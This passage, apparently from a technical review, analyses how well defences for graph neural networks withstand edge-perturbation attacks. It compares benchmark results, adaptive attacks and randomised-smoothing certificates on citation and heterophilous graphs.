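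### What the defences achieve

The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified after one edge change at test time, averaged over the seven attacks. The first row is the corresponding average for the undefended GCN. A dash means the test needed too much computation.

| Defence | Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | – | 26.7 | 25.4 | 30.6 |
| GNNGuard | Discounts edges between unlike nodes | 7.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
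| GRAND | Trains for consistent predictions on randomly altered data | 16.3 | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| RUNG | Discounts edges with large feature differences during averaging | 18.6 | 18.6 | – |
| GARNET | Rebuilds the graph from its dominant spectral patterns | 18.9 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| GCN-Jaccard | Removes edges between nodes with few shared features before training | 20.8 | 19.6 | 28.5 |
| GCORN | Keeps weight matrices close to orthonormal | 22.3 | 19.5 | – |
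| ElasticGNN | Smooths values but tolerates large differences across some edges | 22.5 | 21.3 | 22.2 |
| NoisyGNN | Adds random noise during training | 23.7 | 27.0 | 16.1 |
| RobustGCN | Represents nodes as distributions and discounts uncertain neighbours | 26.8 | 22.0 | 31.4 |

GNNGuard protects far better than the other defences, while RobustGCN is about as vulnerable as a GCN with no defence. On Cora, GNNGuard's misclassification rate stayed between 6% and 8% under all seven attacks. Its protection weakens as attackers change more edges. Averaged over the three citation networks, its misclassification rate rose from 5.5% with one changed edge to 17.6% with five. With five changes, Nettack flipped 25% of its targets on Cora against GNNGuard, compared with 64% against the undefended GCN.

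GRAND's average across attacks is a poor measure of its protection, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. On Cora, the naive baseline flipped 34% of GRAND's targets with one change and 72% with five, compared with 13% and 32% for the undefended GCN, so the defence made the network much easier to mislead with this attack. Ngo and colleagues suggest that existing defences are designed for the kind of edges that optimised attacks choose, and generalise badly to simpler ones.

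### Heterophilous graphs

A single edge change flipped an average of 34% of the undefended models' targets on Chameleon and Squirrel, compared with 28% on the citation networks. With five changes, the average was higher on the citation networks, at 52% compared with 47%. The ranking of the attacks also changed completely. Nettack was the strongest attack on the citation networks, but on Squirrel a single Nettack change flipped only 2% of the GCN's targets, so a test with Nettack alone would have made this GCN look nearly immune. A single change by PR-BCD flipped 70%.

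The results for defences are hard to interpret because a low misclassification rate can mean either that a defence works or that it has deteriorated. Ngo and colleagues conclude in their main text that defences work better on heterophilous graphs because misclassification rates are lower, but in an appendix they treat the same kind of drop, such as GRAND's fall from 19% to 3%, as a sign that the defence deteriorates. GNNGuard scored 0% on Chameleon because it removed every edge, which left a network that ignores the graph. A structural attack can't change such a network's predictions, however few of them were correct to begin with. Distinguishing protection from this kind of collapse also requires checking accuracy on the unaltered graph.

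GNNGuard's results on Squirrel are even less informative. It misclassified exactly 35.73% of targets under four different attacks, whether they changed one edge or five and whether they came before or after training, so this rate cannot measure an attack's strength. RUNG is a more convincing success. It misclassified at most 3% of targets on either graph after one change at test time, but between 6% and 21% when the change came before training.

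### Attacks that know the defence

Even with fair targets and careful tuning, most of these attacks choose edges that mislead an undefended GCN, then test whether the same edges mislead the defended network. Mujkanovic and colleagues argued in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that this makes defences look stronger than they are. They designed adaptive attacks for seven popular defences, and most of the defences did little or no better than an undefended network. Many defences for image classifiers had already been found to seem strong only until someone attacked them directly.

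An adaptive attack on GNNGuard would include the similarity weights in the loss it maximises. It would then tend to link the target to similar nodes of another class, because GNNGuard gives those edges more weight. Ngo and colleagues' benchmark does not include this attack, because they test the case where neither side knows the other's method and exclude attacks built to defeat a particular defence. This is a reasonable model of an outsider who cannot find out what a platform uses. But the 6% to 8% reported for GNNGuard is only a lower limit on the damage an attacker who knows the defence could do.

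They did run PR-BCD directly against two of the defences, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, and found only marginal differences from the version that uses a GCN as a stand-in. On Cora, with one change, the direct attack flipped 24.8% of ElasticGNN's targets and the stand-in version flipped 24.7%. Against RobustGCN with two changes, the direct attack did worse, flipping 49% compared with 58%.

That last result means that PR-BCD's search must have missed better edges, perhaps because RobustGCN's gradients are a poor guide to them. An attacker with full access to the victim could always use the edges that the stand-in version found, so a good search should never do worse. The small differences are therefore weak evidence that these defences withstand adaptive attacks. The benchmark addresses the complaint about inconsistent testing well, but it leaves the objection of Mujkanovic and colleagues largely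 unresolved.

Some newer work includes adaptive tests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present *RGDM*, which adds generated nodes to the attacked graph instead of trying to repair it. The generator learns from the attacked graph, but it selects which edges to rely on and favours low-rank representations, which they found contain more information about the labels and less about the attack. It then produces new labelled nodes with edges to existing ones, and an ordinary or already defended network trains on the enlarged graph.

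The method leaves all the false edges in place. On Citeseer, adding 785 generated edges lowers the ratio of changes to all edges from 25% to about 20.6%, but Wang and colleagues note that this is only because the total number of edges has grown. Any real benefit has to come from the extra labelled examples and the cleaner connections around them. When the method was added to SG-GSR, a strong existing defence, it brought gains that they describe as modest but consistent, and they report that adaptive attacks did not change this conclusion. They also prove a bound on test error, but it applies to a simple linear classifier on fixed representations, not to the graph network that people would use.

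### Certificates

A certificate covers every possible attack within a budget, so it does not depend on whether a tested attack was strong enough. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) provides a certificate for any graph classifier by randomised smoothing, the general method behind APPNP's high certified score on Cora. The method makes noisy copies of the graph, in which each pair of nodes stays as it was, connected or unconnected, with probability β and switches with probability 1 − β. The classifier's most common answer across the copies becomes the prediction, and the size of its majority determines K, the largest number of changed pairs guaranteed not to alter that prediction.

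Suppose β is 0.8 and the classifier predicts the right class on 95% of the noisy copies. If an attacker changes one pair, any given copy becomes at most 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely. The wrong classes' combined share can therefore rise from 5% to at most 20%, so the prediction is safe. If the attacker changes two pairs, the copies in which the noise switches both become 16 times as likely. These are 4% of the original copies, so in the worst case the wrong classes' share rises to 16 × 4% plus the remaining 1%, or 65%. A 95% share for the right class therefore certifies one change but not two. By the same calculation, that share must exceed 87.5% to certify one change, 96.9% for two and 99.2% for three.

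Wang and colleagues proved that this kind of noise cannot certify a larger K without further assumptions about the classifier. The guarantee has a small probability of being wrong because it relies on a sample of copies. Even if 1,000 copies all agree, one can be 99.9% confident only that the true share of copies that agree is above about 99.3%.

The greater drawback is lost accuracy. A typical Cora document is linked to about four documents and not linked to the other 2,703. Switching 20% of its pairs would add about 541 false links, far more than its real citations. With β = 0.999, it would gain fewer than three false links on average, but one changed pair could make a given copy 999 times as likely. The right class would therefore need more than 99.95% of the copies to certify a single change. More noise lets certificates cover more changes but destroys more of the information in the graph.

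For a smoothed GCN on Cora, Wang and colleagues report certified accuracies of 55%, 50% and 49% for up to 5, 10 and 15 changed edges. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions no attack within the budget, adaptive or not, can change. All three budgets exceed the average degree of a Cora node.

But a classifier that ignores the edges is certified against any number of edge changes, because they cannot alter its predictions. In Kipf and Welling's experiments, a network without the graph was 55.1% accurate on Cora. The two studies may have divided the data differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they provide no evidence that the smoothed GCN guarantees higher accuracy than a classifier that uses only the documents' words. The results for whole graphs look worse. On the molecules in MUTAG, a smoothed GIN had a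 certified accuracy of 45% with up to ten changed edges, while always choosing the larger of the two classes would be right about two-thirds of the time.
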